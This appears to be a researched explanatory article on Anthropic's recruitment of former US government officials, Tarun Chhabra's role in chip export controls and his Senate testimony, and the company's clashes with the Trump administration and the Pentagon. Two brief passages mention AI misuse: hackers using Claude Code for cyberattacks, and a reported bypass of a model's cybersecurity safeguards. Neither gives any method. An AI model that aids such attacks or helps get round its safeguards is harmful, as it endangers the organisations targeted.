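# Anthropic's policy and national security hires from government

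## Whom has Anthropic hired from government, and for what work?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that sells access to a family of AI models called Claude. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose along with profit. Since about 2022, it has recruited people who worked on security, technology and economic policy in the US government. Many are employees, while others advise the company from outside, sit on its board, or belong to the trust that elects most of that board.

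Anthropic sells its products to the US government. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), the chief executive listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon to prototype AI for national security, an offer of Claude across the federal government for $1, and deployments on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir. Anthropic hired the head of its government sales from industry. Teresa Carlson, its global head of public sector since July 2026, had done similar work at Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for about two decades, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic taps Microsoft, AWS alum Teresa Carlson to lead public sector work*. Most of the former officials at Anthropic work on policy rather than sales.

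The government also tests the models and restricts who may buy them. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under President Biden to test their models before release. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a government licence for it. In AI they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep such chips out of China. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign sales of Anthropic's two strongest models. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that the administration lifted the ban after about three weeks, once the company had agreed to security commitments.

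This makes access to decision-makers valuable. In Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025), Jack Clark, the co-founder who then ran policy, spoke of the need to be close to policymakers. The company was planning at the time to double its Washington staff. Anthropic reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls, defence procurement and the Pentagon's budget.

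Several of the recruits came from the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates US foreign, defence and security policy for the president. A director there typically has one subject and spends the day getting the departments with a stake in it to agree on a position the president can adopt. NSC staff do not run programmes themselves. People who have done this work know which office makes which decisions, and often know the people in it.

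The table lists the main figures in order of arrival, with the latest role on record as of December 2026.

| Person | Government post | Role at Anthropic | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Sellitto | NSC director for cybersecurity policy, 2015–2018 (Obama, Trump) | Employee: head of international policy | About 2022 |
| Sarah Heck | NSC, global engagement (Obama) | Employee: head of public policy | June 2024 |
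| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser; director of the AI Safety Institute (Biden) | Employee: head of beneficial deployments | March 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | NSC coordinator for technology and national security, 2021–2025 (Biden) | Employee: head of national security policy | By May 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI (Biden) | Outside adviser, as of May 2025 | By May 2025 |
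| Mary Croghan | House Republican staff; first Trump administration | Employee: lobbyist | By May 2025 |
| Benjamin Merkel | Senate liaison (Biden) | Employee: lobbyist | By May 2025 |
| Richard Fontaine | NSC, State Department, aide to Senator McCain | Trustee and member of the advisory council | By August 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | White House special assistant (Obama) | Trustee, then employee: chief global affairs officer | January 2026; August 2026 |
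| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff (Trump, first term) | Board member | February 2026 |
| James Baker | Director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 2015–2025 | Strategist-in-residence | May 2026 |

### Michael Sellitto

Sellitto joined Anthropic well before the hires that later drew attention. He had worked in the State Department's counterterrorism bureau and then as special assistant to Deputy Secretaries of State William Burns and Antony Blinken. From 2015 to 2018, under Obama and into Trump's first term, he was director for cybersecurity policy on the National Security Council staff, where his work was largely diplomatic. He led international engagement on cybersecurity and promoted a framework for "strategic stability in cyberspace", according to his biography at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow. He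 also handled internet governance and the digital economy.

After leaving the White House, he helped set up Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence as its first staff member and founding deputy director. Part of his job was to make the institute known among policymakers, similar to what he went on to do for Anthropic.

His titles there have changed at least twice. In December 2023 he was head of geopolitics and security, and examined how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security, according to a biography from the Singapore AI conference SCAI (2023). By November 2024 he was head of global affairs, and that month the Paris Peace Forum's programme listed him for a round table on how well companies had kept their voluntary AI commitments. In 2026 the Milken Institute listed him as head of international policy. He also sits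 on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that works on safety. He seems to have moved from analysing geopolitics towards representing the company abroad, though short biographies that speakers supply themselves are weak evidence of what they do day to day. The latest title also fits a division of labour, since Chhabra was responsible for national security by 2026.

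### The Biden officials of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly arrived first. She had been a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council and then the first director of the AI Safety Institute, where she oversaw the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. She left the institute in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office, and joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. She is head of beneficial deployments. Her biography at Concordia, a convening organisation, describes the work as ensuring that AI benefits all humanity. The description is vague, but the work does not sound like lobbying or national security.

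Tarun Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security policy. On Biden's NSC, he coordinated strategy on technology competition with China and led the development of export control policy, according to the Aspen Security Forum. Anthropic had hired him by the end of May 2025. In an advert for a *Chief of Staff, National Security Policy*, Anthropic assigned external engagements, strategic positioning and final decisions to the head of national security policy, and day-to-day management of the team to the chief of staff. According to another Anthropic advert, the team designs policy proposals on AI and national security, shapes the company's own rules on the security risks of its products, and supports model testing with public and private partners. Chhabra is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises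 Congress, listed both positions in February 2026.

Ben Buchanan had a looser tie to Anthropic. The Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, described him as an adviser who worked for the company on safety and other issues. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Buchanan spent all four years of the Biden presidency in the White House, as an NSC director for technology and national security and as special adviser for AI, and is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University.

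These three are the best known of a larger group. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that campaigns against people moving between government posts and the companies those posts affect, counted 14 former senior Biden officials at Anthropic in August 2026, compared with 22 at OpenAI and nine at Meta. The project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) still listed Chhabra and two other former NSC staff members, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. It also named Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The project tracks only Biden officials, so its count doesn't measure how many Republicans the same companies employ.

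### Policy staff and lobbyists

Sarah Heck joined Anthropic in June 2024, according to the profile site The Org. She had led policy on public diplomacy and entrepreneurship abroad at Obama's National Security Council, and later worked at the payments company Stripe. The Information reported that in June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican but promoted Heck instead. Clark told the publication that another person would join under Heck as the main contact in Washington, but declined to give that person's party.

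In March 2026 Heck became head of public policy, the role Clark had held, and reported to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. The company was then tripling its policy team and opening a permanent Washington office, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). When it announced the change, Anthropic said Heck's team covers model safety and transparency, energy costs, infrastructure and export controls.

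Anthropic's lobbyists come from both parties. Mary Croghan was a senior Republican aide on the House Judiciary Committee and worked in the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Fox News reported that she served in the first Trump administration, that her colleague Leah Graham worked in George W. Bush's administration and at the Republican National Committee, and that another colleague, Jared Powell, worked for two Republican House members. On the Democratic side, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, was a lawyer in Biden's Justice Department.

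Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, from 2012 until early 2024, and then as Biden's Senate liaison until January 2025. These posts appear in Anthropic's lobbying report, which includes the earlier government posts of newly listed lobbyists. The Daily Beast also identified him as Biden's Senate liaison, but Albergotti wrongly put him with Croghan among the staff "who worked for Republicans".

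Of the seven lobbyists in the same report, three have worked for Republicans (Croghan, Graham and Powell) and three for Democrats (Merkel, Brian Peters and Justin Maturo). Maturo also spent the last months of the Biden presidency at the Pentagon. The entry for the seventh, Anthony Cimino, lists only the House Financial Services Committee, with no party. Anthropic appears to recruit for this balance deliberately, since its advert for a post in *External Affairs, US Federal* asks for someone to build relationships with House Democrats in particular. Amodei's claim in October 2025 that the company had "hired Republicans and Democrats alike" holds for the lobbyists but holds less well one level above them, where Heck, Chhabra and Kelly all served Democratic presidents.

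Anthropic has also paid for Republican help from outside the company. In April 2026 The Daily Beast reported that the company had quietly taken on a former Trump insider as an adviser while suing the administration.

### Advisers and overseers

More of the prominent Republicans serve on bodies whose members are not staff. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. The council is meant to help the company find and develop uses of AI for the United States and close allies in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. It is also meant to deepen partnerships with government and support industry standards for national security uses.

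*Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, in Intelligence Community News, lists all eleven advisers. Five come from the Republican side, five from the Democratic side, and one is a career official. Two are former senators: Roy Blunt, a Republican who sat on the intelligence committee, and Jon Tester, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee that writes the defence budget. Patrick Shanahan was acting secretary of defence under Trump. David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA, and Christopher Fonzone was general counsel to Biden's director of national intelligence. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile under Trump, and Jill Hruby ran it under Biden. Josh Hodges advised the Republican speaker Mike Johnson on national security, and Mike Kuiken did the same for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. Dave Luber, the career official,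 directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Richard Fontaine once advised the Republican senator John McCain.

Fontaine also has a role with more formal power, as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Trustees own no shares in the company, are paid only for their time, and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. Fontaine has worked at the NSC, at the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic attributed his appointment to the growing overlap between AI and national security. He is also chief executive of CNAS, the think tank where Sellitto is a fellow, and critics have objected to that combination of posts. In 2026 the Trust added another former official, Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.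 Anthropic expects him to advise on the economic effects of AI.

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He was deputy White House chief of staff for policy coordination in Trump's first term, and before that chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. As a director, he votes on how the company is run, which the lobbyists and council members cannot do in those roles. Anthropic says the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board later that year, when Vas Narasimhan joined it.

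### The recruits of 2026

James Baker joined Anthropic in May 2026, while agencies across the government were dropping its products after its dispute with the Pentagon. From 2015 to 2025 he directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies long-term military and technological trends. The Trump administration closed the office in March 2025 and brought back a smaller version in October. As strategist-in-residence, Baker is to lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic*. He told Defense One that the greatest risk was "the long-term viability of present institutions in war and in peace", and that he had come to Anthropic partly to work on that question.

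On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and relations with governments worldwide. He worked in three presidential administrations, including as a special assistant in Obama's White House, and served on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. He was later a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2025 he co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law on AI safety that Anthropic endorsed.

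Cuéllar had overseen the company as a trustee since January, and gave up that seat within seven months to take the job. The Trust was to choose a successor. In November, Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) put the number of trustees at four, which suggests that the Trust had chosen one. Fontaine was still a trustee.

The appointment added a layer at the top of the policy organisation. In March, Heck reported directly to Daniela Amodei. Cuéllar now reports to her, a spokesperson told Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, and his duties include the relationship with the US government. Anthropic's announcement does not name the people under him. A remit covering all policy work and government relations would include Heck's team, and probably Sellitto's and Chhabra's.

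## What did Tarun Chhabra do in government, and what has he argued for at Anthropic?

Chhabra argued for chip controls before he joined the Biden White House. He had been a speechwriter for the secretary of defence, a strategic planner on the NSC staff, and a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank founded with money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Scholars there, including Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over the flow of chips and chipmaking machines. By 2021 all three and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, worked for the administration, according to a 2025 history of the controls by The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials.

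### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making advanced chips, as well as supplies for Chinese supercomputers. Companies could still apply for a licence, but the department would normally refuse. The rules also stopped factories outside the United States, such as in Taiwan, from supplying the chips. They relied on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made anywhere with American technology. The first Trump administration had used that rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

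The reasoning began with an assumption by the NSC's technology staff that the abilities of AI models would grow steeply with the computing power available to train them. If so, a small restriction early on would have large effects years later, so it was important to act quickly. The staff also dropped an older rule of thumb that the United States should try to stay about two generations of chips ahead. China could wire together enough older chips to match a smaller number of new ones, so a fixed gap no longer guaranteed an advantage. The new goal, as national security adviser Jake Sullivan put it in September 2022, was "as large of a lead as possible".

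The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* (2026) gives the most detailed account of who did what. Cuéllar led Carnegie before he joined Anthropic. Matheny had the broadest job, overseeing technology policy at home and abroad from a post split between the NSC and the White House science office. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. With his colleague Chris McGuire and the NSC's economics staff, he looked for the points in the chip supply chain where China depended on others, and for the legal powers to cut off its supply at those points.

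Chhabra also had to get Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate, and several former officials told The Wire China that he became a key architect of the policy by doing so. One former Commerce official said that the team took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Most of these people spoke anonymously, and they were describing a former colleague, but the Carnegie account and Chhabra's official biography give him a similar role.

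Alan Estevez ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that issues and enforces export controls. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, had not yet agreed to join when the rules came out. Estevez defended going ahead without them as a "down payment" that would show the allies the United States was serious. Both countries agreed in January 2023 to follow.

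It took more than a year to get that far. The NSC's technology staff settled on their approach in the summer of 2021 and had a plan by the end of that year. The Treasury objected most strongly. Its officials expected China to catch up regardless and preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, as leverage in later negotiations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lobbied hard against the rules. Biden sided with the NSC. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 then gave officials an occasion to act, although one of them told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response.

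Commerce tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and again in December 2024. In January 2025 it added the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. Beyond chips, Chhabra also led policy on American investment in Chinese technology and on data security, according to the Aspen Security Forum. He told the podcast ChinaTalk that he was proudest of building support for such measures in both parties.

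### The testimony of December 2025

On 2 December 2025, Chhabra appeared for Anthropic before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. His written statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), divides the competition with China into three parts, as he had in July on the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code* (2025).

The first part is the frontier, the race to build the most capable models. It depends on energy, talent and computing power, and in Chhabra's view China lags significantly only in computing power. He added that Chinese companies partly make up for this through distillation, training smaller models to imitate larger American ones. The second part is global diffusion, which concerns whose chips, data centres and models the rest of the world builds on. He wanted American models to run on American chips in American data centres, and warned against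 helping China compete worldwide by selling it the parts it lacks, as he thought had happened with 5G telephone networks. The third part is adoption, because a country with the best models could still lose if its companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies were slow to use them.

This led him to the testimony's main claim, that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. The word "controllable" matters because Chhabra conceded that China is ahead on several things Washington cannot restrict. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the net American addition. (At Aspen he had put the American figure at around 56 gigawatts, a ratio of about seven; the Senate figure may subtract plants that closed.) He also said China had more science and engineering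 graduates, an industrial base more than twice the size of America's, and over 200 times the shipbuilding capacity. He seems to have remained interested in manufacturing. Aspen Security Forum's *The Weekly Leaf* (2026) lists him among the people The Chosun Daily quoted from that year's forum, in an article on American gaps in technology and shipbuilding.

Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies produced them in far greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude", or roughly a hundred to one. He took both figures from congressional testimony by two Trump appointees, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, Estevez's successor. Lutnick had said that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. A hundredfold lead would then mean some 20 million American-designed chips a year, so the second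 figure should be read as a rough estimate. Administration officials also disagreed about China's capacity. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export.

Chhabra made four recommendations:

1. Keep strict controls on AI chips. He praised the administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, and urged it to refuse chips close to them in performance, such as the H200. He compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization.
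2. Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. China can smuggle or stockpile chips, but a full set of machines would let it produce them for years. He wanted allied rules to match American ones, restrictions on the whole of China rather than on named factories, and an end to the supply of parts and repairs.
3. Close off remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy chips can rent them through a cloud service, or use an American model over the internet, often through a subsidiary in a third country. He asked Congress and the administration to consider barring companies headquartered in China and other "countries of concern" from frontier models across the industry.
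4. Agree voluntary standards for trustworthy AI with allies. Developers would test models before release and publish the results. Chhabra expected allied markets to prefer American models as a consequence.

The last two would have been good for Anthropic commercially. It already published test results and had already given up its Chinese-owned customers, so an industry-wide rule would have imposed the same loss on its competitors. Chhabra acknowledged that Anthropic lost revenue by giving up those customers, but not that it would benefit if its competitors had to do the same.

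His most vivid evidence also supports the third recommendation better than the first. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The hackers were using an American model remotely, so tighter controls on chip sales to China would not have stopped them.

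### The argument about dependence

The testimony barely addresses the Treasury's old objection that cutting China off only makes it build its own chips sooner. Chhabra had answered it three months earlier in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said China's leaders decided to stop relying on American technology when the first Trump administration acted against Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company. Since then, he said, they have bought foreign technology only until they could make it themselves, then driven out the foreign supplier. If China will build its own chips whatever Washington does, selling to it does not create lasting dependence, and the remaining question is how strong China should be in the meantime.

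He cared about the meantime because he expected AI to become transformative within about three years. He thought this was only more likely than not, perhaps 60 or 70 per cent, but that those odds were enough to justify the controls. His case weakens if progress is slower, because China would have time to build its own supply before the most important systems arrive. He said people should judge the controls by asking where China would be today if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. That's a fair question, but nobody can observe that alternative, so it can't show how much the controls achieved.

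Chhabra said officials had presented the policy in 2022 through the example people could most easily grasp, that computers with these chips could model nuclear explosions and design weapons. This was true, he said, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. The larger concern was what AI would become, and that Chinese companies could not refuse to share it with their army and intelligence services. He acknowledged that most of the chips would still go to ordinary business, and accepted that the policy would harm civilian users.

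Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, rejected even this version. He told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie", since the Chinese army would get the computing power it needed regardless, and that the real aim was economic competition. Chhabra's testimony partly supports Ball, because global market share is one of its three parts. But Chhabra treats economic and military strength as parts of the same contest, so the two disagree mostly about whether controls can slow China's military at all.

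### His verdict on the Biden years

Chhabra told the senators that the Biden administration had not been "decisive or rapid enough" in protecting America's lead. He began his statement by listing his posts at Anthropic and the Hoover Institution, but not the job in which he had led that administration's export control policy.

This judgement of the chip rules is consistent with his record, because he had tried to prevent the delay he was criticising. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC staff had a plan ready in late 2021 and then waited almost a year while other departments argued.

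Chhabra said that talks with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan didn't go far enough or fast enough to stop China stockpiling equipment. His biography says that he led American diplomacy on these matters, and it names Japan and South Korea among the partners. He was therefore partly responsible for the shortfall, though Raimondo took a larger part in the chip negotiations after 2022, and the Dutch and Japanese governments never accepted everything Washington asked for.

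He criticized the administration more gently in September. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, complained about the slow pace, Chhabra agreed that the administration could have done "more, faster", but described the delay as a normal result of weighing industry's interests against national security. The harsher wording of his testimony suited a hearing with a Republican chairman, but he did not disown the Biden team's work there. He also credited the team with "watershed" efforts and said that its controls meaningfully constrained China.

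### Did the hire set Anthropic's position?

Anthropic's support for chip controls predates its hiring of Chhabra, who designed them, so the hire is unlikely to explain it. In early January 2025, while Chhabra was still at the White House, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for strong chip controls in The Wall Street Journal. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model that came close to the best American ones, and many observers concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had become more important, because DeepSeek had shown that China did not lack engineers and would go further with more chips.

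Anthropic then made this position company policy. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to tighten the controls, and on 30 April it urged the Commerce Department to keep the AI diffusion rule, with some changes. The April appeal is weaker evidence than the January essay that the position predated Chhabra's arrival, because he had joined by the end of May and his exact starting date isn't public. But Amodei had held the position for months by then, and Chhabra cited Amodei's view of DeepSeek in the ChinaTalk interview.

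So Anthropic more likely hired someone who already agreed with its chief executive. The two may also have drawn on some of the same people. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the NSC used informal channels to leading AI companies when it first assessed the case for controls, though Carnegie does not name them.

His influence is more plausible in the details. The proposals on spare parts, repairs and matching allied rules come from problems he had worked on in government, and at the hearing Anthropic had a witness who had negotiated such rules. His influence is hardest to judge in the September 2025 decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic had long refused to sell in China, and it now also cut off companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by owners headquartered in China or another unsupported region.

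Chhabra was head of national security policy by then, and the new rule closely follows his reasoning. Chinese companies had been setting up subsidiaries abroad to use Claude, and Chinese law can compel them to help the intelligence services. High volumes of use also made distillation harder to detect. When Schneider credited him with making companies earn less money, Chhabra called the ban "very much a leadership decision" and pointed to Amodei's views. An employee would probably say that either way, so his answer doesn't rule out that he proposed the ban.

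### What the government did next

The first recommendation failed on 8 December 2025, six days after the hearing, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. By late January, CSET's *Nvidia’s Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026), a notice of an article in WIRED, called the change a reversal of American export controls. The administration still blocked sales of Blackwell chips to China. It had reversed itself once before, when it banned Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and relented that summer, so Chhabra had reason to worry about the H200 when he testified.

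The Trump administration had not carried out the second recommendation by June 2026, even though its own AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for stronger controls on chipmaking equipment and for pressure on allies to match them.

On the third, the government did restrict access to American models, though not in the way Chhabra had asked. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely only that week. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, though the order did not require this. Its other models stayed available.

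Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order, but the account of the reasons comes from Anthropic.

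| | Anthropic's ban, September 2025 | Chhabra's proposal, December 2025 | Commerce directive, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Companies with majority owners headquartered in China or another restricted region | Companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern | All foreign nationals |
| Which models | Claude | Frontier models from all American developers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
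| Reason | Chinese state access, competition, distillation | National security and global competitiveness | A way round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic |

The directive restricted access by a person's nationality, whereas Anthropic's ban depends on who owns the customer. A Canadian engineer on a work visa at a Californian bank lost access under the directive but could use Claude under Anthropic's rules. An American working for a Chinese-owned company in Singapore kept access under the directive but was barred by Anthropic's rules. The directive also cut off allied countries, where Chhabra wanted American AI to spread as widely as possible. He had asked the government to regulate who may use American models, but there is no sign that his testimony led to the directive, and Anthropic reported a different reason for it.

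Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and access began to return the next day. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department reviewed the national security concerns before withdrawing the directive.

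## Why did the hires anger the Trump administration, and was its reading fair?

By the time of that directive, Trump officials had been complaining about Anthropic's recruits for a year. They saw a company that employed former Biden officials and lobbied against Trump's policies, and concluded that it was a political opponent. Most of their facts were right, but the conclusion is weaker, partly because OpenAI employed more former Biden officials than Anthropic, by the Revolving Door Project's count, and stayed on much better terms with the White House.

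### The complaints of 2025

Albergotti first reported the administration's objections in Semafor on 30 May 2025. Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws proposed in Trump's budget bill. At a White House meeting, officials objected to the lobbying and to Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff, including Kelly and Chhabra. Amodei had also annoyed them by predicting that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

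The White House argued that fifty different sets of state rules would slow innovation. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), while OpenAI and Google pushed for it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

The officials' second policy grievance concerned chip sales to the Gulf. The administration had just agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, hoping to crowd China out of the region. Buchanan, a main designer of the AI diffusion rule that had restricted such sales, opposed the deals. Albergotti does not say whether he did so on Anthropic's behalf. Clark was more equivocal in public, accepting the case for building American-led data centres abroad but comparing them to factories that could make "both cars and tanks" and would therefore need close security.

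Much of this comes from a few unnamed people. One person described the White House meeting to Albergotti, one described Buchanan's opposition, and two described the lobbying. The Information later cited two people who said the hires had aggravated officials working on AI, but one or both may also have been Semafor's sources. Crouse (2025) writes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* that The Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed sources, reported in September that David Sacks took the hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that Anthropic would not align with his agenda.

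Sacks made the complaint publicly in October, in response to an essay by Clark on his fears about AI. He said Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people into accepting rules that would serve the company. Two days later he denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic. He said the company had chosen to position itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", as Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* reported.

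The Biden-era hires were one part of Sacks's evidence. He also cited Amodei's support for Kamala Harris, Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Anthropic's published criticism of the moratorium and of Trump's chip export policy, according to CNBC. Sacks also accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner.

Amodei replied on 21 October without naming Sacks. He wrote that every major AI company had hired policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic chose people for their "expertise, integrity, and competence". He said the company had opposed only one provision of the budget bill, the moratorium, because it blocked state action without offering a federal standard. He also listed areas of agreement, including Trump's AI Action Plan and the expansion of energy supply.

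### The Pentagon dispute

The argument returned in 2026 in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which bars Anthropic's technology from defence work and had previously applied only to foreign companies. Heck had attended Amodei's meeting with Hegseth three days earlier, according to AIChief. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department?* reports that Chhabra's national security team was involved in the negotiations, but not what Chhabra did. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal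 judge in San Francisco found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

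Sacks brought up the hires again on 1 March, two days after the designation. He was responding to a 2024 video in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had planned to limit AI to two or three large companies under government control. Sacks wrote that this was true, and that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic after the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that republished the post, said the post drew nearly 60 million views. The group went further than Sacks, stating that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the plan. Neither the post nor the group's article names an official who attended Andreessen's meetings and then joined the company, and the account of what officials said there comes from Andreessen.

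The hires seem to have mattered less in the negotiations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected that Anthropic's terms ruled out ordinary military work and that the company might cut off access during an operation. He came closest to mentioning the recruits when he told an interviewer that he did not want contractors using a model with a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an email he sent Anthropic on 4 March, five days after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on language. If he had thought the staff made the company untrustworthy, better contract language would not have solved his problem.

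### Do the hires show partisan intent?

Sacks and others took the hires and the company's opposition to Trump's policies as evidence that Anthropic had recruited Biden's people to carry on a partisan fight. Some Trump opponents read the hires the same way. The Daily Beast joked in 2025 that the Democrats now "have their own AI company".

Anthropic did hire former Biden officials, but Sacks exaggerated their role when he claimed, as CNBC reported, that they led its government relations team. Heck, who got the top government relations job in 2025, had worked for Obama. Kelly's job was to spread beneficial uses of AI, and Buchanan was an outside adviser. Chhabra fits the description best, though he works on national security policy rather than relations with the government as a whole.

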